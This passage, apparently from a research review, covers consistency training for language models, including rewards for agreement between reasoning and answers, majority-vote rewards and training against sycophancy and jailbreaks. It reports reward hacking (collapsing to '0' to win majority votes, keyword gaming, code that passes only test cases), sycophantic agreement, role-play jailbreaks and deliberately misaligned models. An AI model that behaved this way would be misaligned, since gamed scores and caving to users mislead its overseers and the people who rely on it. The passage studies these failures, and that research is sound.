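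For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the method reduced the contradiction rate by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Yadla says that the method preserved overall accuracy, but doesn't claim that it raised it. A model can contradict itself less without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 20 of 100 pairs of equivalent yes/no questions. Those 20 pairs contain 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If training makes 10 of the pairs consistently right and the other 10 consistently wrong, the contradictions disappear but there are still 20 right answers.

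Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, report consistency and accuracy separately on logical forms that their models never trained on. Their method, LoGIST, isn't a penalty on inconsistency. It translates each problem into a decision diagram, a graph that comes out the same for all logically equivalent versions, and feeds an encoding of this graph into the language model's layers. They trained the models on problems with "if" rules and tested them on equivalent problems that used double negatives, or "either not A, or B" in place of "if A, then B". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when each step of a problem could use a different rewording:

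| Training | Answers that changed | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 19.0% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
| Worked solutions, LoGIST | 15.8% | 69.3% | 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 71.0% | 61.8% |
| PPO, LoGIST | 13.9% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 37.1% | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| GRPO, LoGIST | 16.6% | 73.0% | 66.8% |

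(PPO and GRPO are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.)

The model trained on worked solutions and the model trained with GRPO were almost equally accurate on the new wording, but one changed its answer nearly twice as often as the other. Under GRPO, LoGIST reduced inconsistency by 20.5 points. If each of those disagreements had been between a right answer and a wrong one, and training had always replaced the wrong one, average accuracy over the two wordings would have risen by about 10 points, but it rose by about 3.5. Under PPO, inconsistency fell by 16.7 points and average accuracy rose by about 1. Much of the new agreement was therefore on wrong answers, although some was on right ones.

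Liu and colleagues also tried putting the diagram into the prompt as text. Accuracy on the new wording rose only from 63.5% to 63.9%, and inconsistency rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. Explaining the replacement rules in the prompt also gave two larger models little or no benefit. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B without LoGIST. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of these models' answers changed when the wording changed, about 20 points more than when the same question was repeated. Those models are older than the ones Potash tested.

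### Generating the consequences

An anchored rule amounts to a label for its conclusion, so a developer could skip the special loss and train on the conclusions as text. Deductive Closure Training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the language model itself to generate the text. Given some seed statements, the model writes others that the seeds imply or contradict. The method then looks for the most probable set of statements without contradictions and fine-tunes the model on it.

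Suppose the seed is "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the model generates "parliament sits in Canberra" and "parliament sits in Sydney", giving them probabilities of 80% and 30%. The two statements cannot both be true. If the probabilities are independent, accepting only the first scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, accepting only the second scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and rejecting both scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model would then train on "parliament sits in Canberra". ConCoRD's solver makes this kind of choice while a model is in use, but here training on the result changes the model's weights.

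The method relies on the seeds to keep it tied to facts. If they come from a trusted source, it extends reliable information to its consequences, but if the model generates them, the selection step can keep a misconception the model is confident in, along with the statements that follow from it.

### Rules and running costs

Deductive Closure Training needs no hand-written rules, but it depends on the model's ability to infer what follows from a statement. If the model has wrongly learned that the largest city is always the capital, the consequences it generates will include that mistake. Semantic loss uses rules that a person can inspect one by one, but someone has to collect them, and most rules about the world have exceptions. The rules of Li and colleagues hold for any sentences, so the researchers could train on randomly paired image captions. The logical transformations that Yadla and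 Liu and colleagues use are similarly general, so they can't be used to check whether a premise is true.

The methods add computation at different stages. Deductive Closure Training has to generate and compare extra text before training starts. With semantic loss, the model must assess every statement in a rule at each training step, though a single GPU was enough for the models with 7 billion parameters. Once trained, the model runs at its normal speed. The trained Macaw answered the BeliefBank questions in about 2,400 seconds, while ConCoRD needed about 3,700 with the same base model. LoGIST has to translate every new question into logic to build a diagram for it, although Liu and colleagues report that the added delay is negligible.

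None of these losses checks the rules it receives. Calanzone and colleagues warn that incorrect or conflicting rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency, and that a malicious developer could use invalid rules to steer a model toward chosen conclusions.

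## Consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning

Semantic loss works because the probability a model gives to "yes" changes smoothly with its weights. A written chain of thought is different. It is a fixed string of words, and a judge model's verdict that two of its steps conflict has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the slope of the average reward is

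$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is a response, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes it. The only slope on the right is that of the model's own probability, which is why the reward can come from any program. The disadvantage is that the model learns only from the responses it happens to write, which makes the signal noisy.

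### One training step

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Weather-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about weather maps. When they rewarded only correct answers and the correct format, about a third of the trained model's responses contradicted themselves. The reasoning might support option C, for example, while the final answer was A. They therefore added a reward for agreement between the two:

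$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{agreement}} + 0.6\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

A training step works like this:

1. The model writes five responses to one question, each with its reasoning and its final answer in separate, marked parts.
2. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, reads the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the final answer. It picks the option that the reasoning best supports, or reports that it can't tell.
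3. The agreement reward is 1 if the judge's pick matches the final answer and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Training makes the words of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely, usually with a limit on how far the probabilities can move in one step.

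This way of comparing responses within a group is the defining feature of GRPO. Here is an invented group of five well-formatted responses, scored first with weights of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for accuracy, then with the agreement reward included:

| Response | Reward without agreement | Advantage | Reward with agreement | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reasoning agrees | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
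| Right, reasoning disagrees | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, reasoning disagrees | 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.1 | −1.37 |

Without the agreement reward, training reinforces the first two responses equally, although the second reached the right option despite its reasoning. With the agreement reward, the first response has a clearly larger advantage. The second response's advantage is still positive because accuracy has twice the weight of agreement.

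The agreement reward is less helpful when a question is too hard for the model. If all five answers are wrong and only one disagrees with its reasoning, all five would score the same without the agreement reward, and the model would learn nothing. With it, the four consistent responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and the inconsistent one has −2. On such questions, the model therefore learns to make its answers agree with its reasoning, but not to answer correctly.

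### Agreement between reasoning and answer

The agreement reward almost eliminated the contradictions that Wu and colleagues were measuring. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 33.2% of responses contradicted themselves, compared with 1.8% with the new reward. Accuracy on the weather questions differed by only 1.5 points, at 51.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.9% with the new reward, up from 43.1% before any training.

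The share of responses that were wrong but consistent rose from between 26% and 41% to at least 45%, based on the reported accuracy and kinds of contradiction. In the additional cases, someone who reads the reasoning before trusting a forecast no longer has a contradiction to warn them of the error.

A model also shouldn't necessarily resolve a contradiction by following its reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 10.9% of responses gave a right answer after reasoning that supported a wrong one, while 8.0% gave a wrong answer after reasoning that supported the right one. If the model had switched to the option its reasoning supported in all these cases, accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points.

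The best evidence that the agreement reward produced more than an apparent improvement comes from 324 weather and climate questions in a separate science test. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 79.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose to 86.5% with the agreement reward. The 7-point difference between the two methods is about 22 questions.

Wu and colleagues used the same judge for training and for measuring contradictions afterwards. They had found nearly perfect agreement between its judgments and human annotations of 300 responses, but training can lead a model toward the responses that a judge gets wrong. They call the resulting reasoning faithful, but reasoning written to fit an option already chosen would pass both their test and Ali and colleagues' compatibility check. Training on the reasoning text may also make that text less useful for monitoring.

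Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, used a broader contradiction check for a model that interprets emotions in images and video. A judge model gives a chain of thought 1.0 if it finds no contradiction and 0.1 if it finds any. The full reward is

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{structure}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{process}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The content reward measures whether the answer is right, and the structure reward measures whether the expected steps appear in order. The process reward measures how many different words like "belief" and "intention" appear. A reasoning chain with ten contradictions gets the same 0.1 as a chain with one.

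The weights score a right answer with a contradictory chain only slightly above a wrong answer with a consistent chain. If both responses earn full marks for structure and process, they score 1.6 and 1.5. They would tie if contradictory chains got zero instead of 0.1. Under the weights of Wu and colleagues, the corresponding scores were 0.7 and 0.4.

Adding the consistency reward to the structure and content rewards raised the average score from 62.6 to 65.1 on recognising emotions, from 61.1 to 64.0 on interpreting them in context, and from 59.3 to 62.8 on explaining their causes. But the judge checks for conflicts with the images, sound and text as well as within the chain. If a chain describes a frowning man as smiling, the judge can mark it down even when the rest of the chain agrees. The experiment doesn't separate the two checks, so some of the gain may have come from more accurate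 descriptions.

The process reward shows how easily a model can exploit a crude measure. Giving it a weight of 0.1 raised the overall average from 64.0 to 64.7, but a weight of 0.5 lowered the average to 62.3. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to the model favouring keywords over correct logic.

### Keeping two rewards apart

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the large judge with a small text classifier, a version of ModernBERT. They collected about 719,000 responses from models in training, had GPT-5 label whether each one's reasoning and answer agreed, and used a sample of 90,000 to train and test the classifier. Like an NLI model, it treats the question and reasoning as a premise and the answer as a hypothesis. The reward is the probability it assigns to the two being consistent. The classifier matched 97% of GPT-5's labels on visual puzzles but only 81% on maths, where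 it missed about a quarter of the inconsistent responses.

Adding a continuous consistency reward to a right-or-wrong reward can give small differences in consistency too much weight. Suppose all four responses in a group are right, and their consistency rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The total rewards differ by at most 0.1, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers would get the same advantages without a consistency reward. As a model improves and more groups contain only right answers, small differences in consistency come to dominate the training.

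Cao and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages separately and then add them:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}} + \epsilon} + \beta\,\frac{r_i^{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation for each reward, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used for maths and puzzles, the advantages in the example shrink to +0.5 and −0.5. For spatial questions they used 0.05.

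They compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of right answers and the second is the percentage of responses whose reasoning and answer disagreed:

| Benchmark | No consistency reward | Rewards added together | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial questions) | 77.8, 8.1 | 76.1, 1.2 | 78.2, 7.4 |
| MathVision | 13.0, 15.8 | 14.1, 10.6 | 17.0, 8.3 |
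| MathVista | 67.9, 9.9 | 68.1, 0.5 | 69.3, 6.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1, 16.3 | 75.3, 0.6 | 76.6, 3.4 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3, 12.5 | 30.8, 3.3 | 31.8, 2.5 |

Adding the rewards together nearly eliminated inconsistency on three benchmarks, but on two of them the model was less accurate than with no consistency reward. Computing the advantages separately gave the highest accuracy on every benchmark, but it beat training without a consistency reward by more than 1.5 points only on MathVision.

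Even there, much of the new consistency was consistency in error. A breakdown of the MathVision responses has the share that were right and consistent rising from 9.1% to 15.5%, while the share that were wrong and consistent rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. (The breakdown implies much more inconsistency than the table does, perhaps because the rates in the table leave out responses that the judge could not evaluate.)

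Results for smaller models further weaken the evidence that accuracy and consistency are linked. A model with 2 billion parameters improved its accuracy on PuzzleVQA from 51.1% to 63.4%, yet practically all its responses were inconsistent before and after training. On MathVision, the same model became less accurate and less consistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small model may not write enough meaningful reasoning for the reward to work on.

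Cao and colleagues also tried a large judge, GPT-4o-mini, as the reward model for the spatial questions. Inconsistency fell to 6.0%, compared with 7.4% with their classifier, but accuracy was lower (75.3% compared with 78.2%) and a larger share of the responses were consistently wrong.

### Errors that carry forward

The rewards described so far compare a chain with its answer or look for any contradiction. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) score every step, on a task where a computer can work out what each step should contain. Their model, CodeThinker, predicts the output of a short program by working through it in blocks and writing down the values of the variables after each one. The training software runs the program and compares the actual values with those CodeThinker wrote.

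An early mistake cancels the credit for everything after it. Let $\delta_t$ be 1 if block $t$ and its values are correct and 0 otherwise, and let $w_t$ be the block's weight, which is higher for code with more branches and loops. The process reward is

$$R_{\text{process}} = 2\,\delta_{\text{format}}\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \prod_{j=1}^{t} \delta_j}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}$$

where $\delta_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted trace. The product becomes zero at the first error and stays there. A further 2 points are available for the right output, but only if the process reward is at its maximum.

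For example, a program might set a total to zero, add the numbers from 0 to 999, and double the result. The total should be 0, then 499,500, then 999,000. If the model writes 0, 499,000 and 999,000, its second value is wrong but its output is right. With equal weights, scoring each block separately would give it two thirds of the process reward, or 1.33. The carry-forward rule gives it one third, or 0.67, and nothing for the output. The rule penalises the same fault as in step 4 of the ticket problem, a correct answer that the preceding work doesn't support.

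CodeThinker predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method on the same base model. The carry-forward rule contributed little. In a version without CodeThinker's special sampling method, removing the rule lowered accuracy by 0.22 points, while removing the whole process reward lowered it by 0.92.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that their reward does not completely resolve reward hacking, meaning high scores earned without doing the task properly, although they claim it can. After training, the model completed an average of 55% of the blocks in a program before its first error, up from 15%. At least 45% of its traces must therefore contain an error, but only 17% of its outputs were wrong. If the two averages cover the same problems, at least 27% of responses had a correct output after a faulty trace, although some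 of the faults may be mismatched block boundaries.

CodeThinker's reward tracks truth because the correct values come from running the program. "Consistency" here means agreement with what the code does, so the method can't be applied directly to questions that have no equivalent check, such as which of two medical treatments to choose.

### Smooth paths

Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *StaRPO*, wanted step-level rewards that need neither correct steps nor a judge model. They represent each reasoning step $k$ by a point $h_k$, the average of the model's activations over the words of that step, and reward the shape of the path through these points. If $\Delta h_k = h_k - h_{k-1}$ is the move from one step to the next, the two rewards are

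$$r_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{K-2}\sum_{k=3}^{K} \cos(\Delta h_k, \Delta h_{k-1}), \qquad r_{\text{global}} = \frac{\lVert h_K - h_1\rVert}{\sum_{k=2}^{K} \lVert h_k - h_{k-1}\rVert + \epsilon}$$

The printed version of the first sum starts at $k=2$, where there is no earlier move to compare with. The local reward measures whether successive moves point the same way. The global reward divides the distance between the first and last points by the length of the path. Both are about 1 for a straight path. If the path turns at a right angle between two equal moves, the local reward is 0 and the global reward is 0.71. If the path returns to its starting point along the same line, they are −1 and 0.

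StaRPO adds these rewards to the accuracy reward, each with its own weight. On four maths and science benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% accuracy with ordinary GRPO and 45.3% with StaRPO, while a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.1% and 57.7%. CPPO, which discards uninformative responses during training and doesn't score steps, reached 44.9% and 56.8%, so most of the accuracy gain is possible without these rewards. The difference between StaRPO and CPPO was larger in the share of responses without a detected logical error, which for the smaller model was 44.9% with StaRPO and 41.1% with CPPO.

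The link between a smooth path and sound logic is weak. Zhang, Mo and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They found that unusual values of the two measures were associated with three kinds of error: drifting off the task, skipping steps and repeating them. Ten of their 12 significance tests passed the 5% threshold, but only one would pass after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

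A straight path can also end at a wrong answer, as the Sydney syllogism does by moving steadily from premise to conclusion. A careful solution that goes back to correct a mistake may turn sharply, and would then lose reward for the correction. Zhang, Mo and colleagues associate very high values of the local measure with repetition, yet the reward as printed keeps increasing with that measure.

### Rewarding the majority answer

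If nobody knows the right answers, a developer can reward agreement between answers instead of accuracy. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the provisional label, and every response that gives that answer receives a reward of 1. A developer can also reward matching answers to paired prompts.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model can exploit a reward for matching the majority answer by answering "0" to every maths problem. All of its responses then agree, so all of them receive full marks. A response could even work out that Mia should get £8 change, then write "0" and still receive full marks, because the vote counts only final answers.

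This degenerate solution follows from the definition of the reward. If a model gives its most common answer with probability $m$, and the group is large enough for that answer to win the vote, the average reward is $m$. This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model always gives the same answer to a question, whether or not it is correct, so a model that always answers "0" gets the same reward as one that is always right.

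Collapse doesn't require anything as blatant as "0". Suppose a model answers the ticket problem with £9 40% of the time and with the correct £8 35% of the time, and each update doubles the odds of whichever answer leads the vote:

| Updates | £9 (wrong) | £8 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

Agreement has more than doubled, while accuracy has fallen by about three quarters. The reward strengthens whichever answer starts ahead, so if the two answers' starting probabilities had been swapped, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 84%.

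A majority reward can still work well over a whole dataset. It gives every response the same reward as an answer key would when the vote is right, and a wrong vote often does limited damage because the model's probability of giving the right answer was already low.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions and rewarded for giving its own most common answer. On 70 of them, the right answer leads with 60% of the probability. On the other 30, a wrong answer leads with 40% and the right one has 20%. For a very small update, the gain in accuracy on each of the 70 is proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, three times the loss on each of the 30, which is proportional to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the questions don't affect one another, accuracy starts at 48% and approaches 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer led at the start.

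The advantage is temporary if wrong votes are common. If the right answer leads on only 30 of the 100 questions, accuracy starts at 32%. It rises at first, because 30 × 0.24 is more than 70 × 0.08, but it eventually falls to 30%. An early improvement therefore doesn't show that further training is safe. In a real model, training on one question also affects the answers to others, because the same weights produce them all. A method learned on questions where the vote is right can fix wrong answers to other questions, and a habit of answering "0" can spread in the same way.

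The proportion of responses that get the correct reward can be misleading here. Suppose that out of 100 responses to a hard question, ten give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other 85 all give different wrong answers. The majority reward is correct for those 85, because they are wrong and get no reward. But the update still makes the right answer less likely, because it reinforces only the ten responses that share a wrong answer.

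### Safeguards against collapse

An accuracy reward has the best support, because a model that collapses to a single wrong answer loses it. It doesn't have to dominate completely. Wu and colleagues varied its weight for a model trained on one of their seven kinds of map, while keeping the format weight at 0.1:

| Agreement weight | Accuracy weight | Weather questions | Separate science test |
|---|---|---|---|
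| 0 | 0.9 | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 56.1% | 87.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 56.6% | 84.6% |

On the science test, scores at agreement weights of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by two questions, so the results don't establish the best weight. The drop at 0.5 is ten questions, which is consistent with the model starting to gain agreement at the expense of accuracy. When all the answers in a group are wrong, an accuracy reward gives every response the same score, but a consistency reward can still separate them.

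Where there are no correct answers, a developer can use the original model as a fixed reference. Liao and colleagues did this for judge models that apply many rules at once. They recorded the original model's verdict on each rule separately, twice per rule, and froze those verdicts. Counting "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the target for a scenario is the highest of the single-rule verdicts $Y_i^{(0)}$, and a verdict $\hat Y$ on the whole set earns

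$$r(\hat Y) = \Pr\big[\hat Y = \max_i Y_i^{(0)}\big]$$

where the probability comes from the two recorded samples. If the targets came from the model in training, it could earn a perfect score by answering "no" to every rule and every set. With frozen targets, "no" pays only where the original model tended to find no violation.

Liao and colleagues also rewarded the model for giving a complete list of rule verdicts and for giving a final verdict that agreed with the list. Because the model could make the two agree by changing the list, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate of Gemma-4-31B, the judge they trained, fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. There is good evidence against collapse, because training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on whole sets but only 3.7% of those on single rules, and the model still used all three verdicts.

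Agreement with the frozen verdicts is not evidence of accuracy, because those verdicts include the original model's mistakes. With 57 rules and two samples for each, one mistaken "yes" among the 114 verdicts makes "violated" at least 50% likely to be the target. Training can therefore make a judge stricter because of random errors. Freezing the verdicts stops the standard from drifting, but someone still has to check whether the standard was right at the start.

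Stopping training early takes fewer resources and might have preserved more of the gain in Qiu and colleagues' experiment with repeated revision. Wu and colleagues kept the version of their model that did best on a separate set of questions, but this method requires correct answers to those questions. Without those answers, the developer can see only that agreement is still rising, which also happens during a collapse.

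Cao and colleagues instead switched off the consistency reward partway through training on some tasks. For the spatial questions, they introduced the reward after 200 steps with a weight of 0.3, halved the weight every 40 steps, and removed the reward once its weight fell below 0.05, so it was active for only about 100 steps. In their formula for separate advantages, dividing by the standard deviation cancels a common weight almost entirely, so the gradual decline should matter much less than the final cut-off. The schedule is a plausible precaution, but they didn't isolate its effect.

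The last safeguard is to examine how the model arrives at an answer instead of just counting votes. After each step of a response, Zhang, Yao and colleagues measure the probability the model assigns to each final answer that its responses gave, averaged over the words of the answer. The consistency of a response is the share of these points at which its own answer is the most probable. Its volatility is the position, counting from zero, of the last point at which another answer is the most probable, divided by the number of points. For example, if a response has five points and its own answer leads at the second, fourth and fifth, its consistency is 3/5. Another answer last leads at the third point, which is position 2, so its volatility is 2/5.

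In tests on maths and general knowledge questions, correct responses tended to settle on their answer earlier and waver less. The reward averages consistency over all responses with the same answer, so an answer given by fewer responses can receive a higher reward. If four responses give £9 with a consistency of 0.4 and three give £8 with a consistency of 0.8, the reward favours £8, while a majority vote would favour £9.

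The simplest version of the reward subtracts volatility from consistency. Zhang, Yao and colleagues preferred one that is less sensitive to outliers. It represents each response as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and adds up the arrows:

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\big) \right\rVert$$

where $G$ is the number of responses with the same answer. They say that this keeps the intended effect of volatility, but the formula rewards responses for having similar volatility, not for having little of it. Two responses with a consistency of 0.6 earn 0.6 if neither wavers, and also 0.6 if both have a volatility of 0.8. If one has a volatility of 0 and the other 0.8, they earn 0.55.

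Training without correct answers, but with a further reward for exploring less likely reasoning, brought a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 51.2% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with the correct answers. A Qwen model of the same size reached 68.2%, ahead of GRPO.

This reduces the reward for a sudden switch to "0", because a chain that has worked out £8 will usually make £8 more probable than "0" along the way. But it doesn't help once every response gives the same answer, because there is no other answer to compare it with. Zhang, Yao and colleagues exclude such questions because the model can learn little from them.

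The first measurement also comes before the model has written any reasoning, so a response can have perfect consistency only if its answer was already the most likely one at that point. Such a response could score close to zero on Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' measure of causal importance. Training on the consistency reward could therefore teach a model to settle on an answer before it reasons.

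## Effects on sycophancy, reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour

Rewarding a model for giving consistent answers strengthens whichever answer it already favours. Consistency training might affect behaviour in the same way, making a model that is mostly honest or mostly sycophantic more reliably so. In experiments, it has reduced sycophancy in some cases and increased it in others, and the difference seems to depend largely on how the model behaved before the training.

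### Training a model to ignore a cue

Suppose a user asks whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer such questions as if the user had given no opinion. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

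1. The model answers the plain question, called the clean prompt, and writes out its reasoning.
2. A program adds a cue that favours a randomly chosen option. The result is the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give its clean answer to the wrapped prompt.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with the model's own answer as the label:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

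Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $y_t$ for word $t$ of the clean answer. The cue is random because a cue that always favoured a wrong option would teach the model to do the opposite of what users suggest.

Chua and colleagues trained on one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, and tested on that and eight others. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. The control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

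| Cue | Original | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

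The training carried over to most of the other cues, but it had little effect on the model's tendency to copy a bad argument. It reduced sensitivity to the order of options no more than the control did. Options always appear in some order, so there is no prompt without that cue for the model to learn from.

The best argument for comparing answers across prompts is that some biased responses look fine in isolation. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses gave the biased answer and defended it with coherent reasoning. After bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the share fell to 15.1%.

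The side effects were small. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, probably because of the extra fine-tuning, since it fell to 61.1% in the control. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model became no more consistent across paraphrases of a question, so resistance to users' opinions didn't make it more consistent in general.

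These tests always pushed the model toward a wrong answer, so a model that ignored its users completely would do very well, even though real users are sometimes right. If the model's clean answer is "Sydney" and the random cue favours Canberra, the correct answer, BCT trains the model to keep its mistake.

### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the model to have the same activations on the wrapped prompt as the original model had on the clean one:

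$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation after layer $l$ at word $t$. The average covers all layers, but only the words that both prompts share at the end, because matching at every position made training unstable. The second term is frozen, so the model can't lower the loss by changing its behaviour on clean prompts.

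Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They copied activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed wrapped ones. The share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Copying at a single layer raised it only to 65%.

They then trained five models. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of wrong suggestions that the model resisted, and the second is its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions:

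| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9, 61.0 | 61.7, 61.6 | 64.0, 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4, 76.9 | 80.0, 78.7 | 82.4, 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1, 65.9 | 74.0, 66.0 | 73.3, 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8, 81.4 | 79.5, 82.3 | 80.1, 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, 90.3 | 89.2, 89.1 | 86.7, 87.8 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. On Gemini, the largest commercial model in the experiment, BCT gained 3.2 points and ACT gained 0.7, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with BCT and 2.5 with ACT. Gemini had less room to improve, but the larger gains may still not carry over to stronger models. Using the model's own answers mattered, as Gemini's MMLU accuracy dropped to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

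For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request and the wrapped prompt hides it, for example in a role-play. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean but answered when wrapped. On one test, BCT reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. Gemini also answered fewer harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. Such prompts are rare in ordinary use, and Irpan and colleagues report that milder BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

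The two methods also change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but moved the activations further apart. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the BCT loss. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* similarly finds that methods that match activations converge on a shared correction in the middle layers, and that training on outputs produces a different change. Consistent outputs therefore don't show that the model processes the two prompts in the same way.

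### Starting from a model that misbehaves

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered their jailbreak data. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the starting model is bad. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, they deliberately fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways. The percentages are the average rates of misbehaviour before consistency training:

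- **Reward hacking (76%).** For example, the model writes code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment (18%).** After training on subtly risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation (40%).** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy (78%).** The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, such as "I think GCD(48, 18) is 8. Is that right?" (It is 6.)

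The study used 108 models, 27 for each of four kinds of misbehaviour. Each set of 27 included five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each trained with five random seeds, and two with 70 billion parameters, each trained with one seed.

In five of the seven consistency methods, Africa and Mani fine-tuned each misbehaving model on new training labels it had written itself. One method samples three responses and keeps the most confident. Another produces three responses, each with a different rule for choosing words, and a separate ranking model picks one. A third keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In the fourth, the model revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it attaches its own score to its response. The other two methods were versions of BCT and ACT.

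For the models with up to 20 billion parameters, the table shows the average change in misbehaviour in percentage points and the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell. The control trains on one unselected response per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. The control covers four of the five models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
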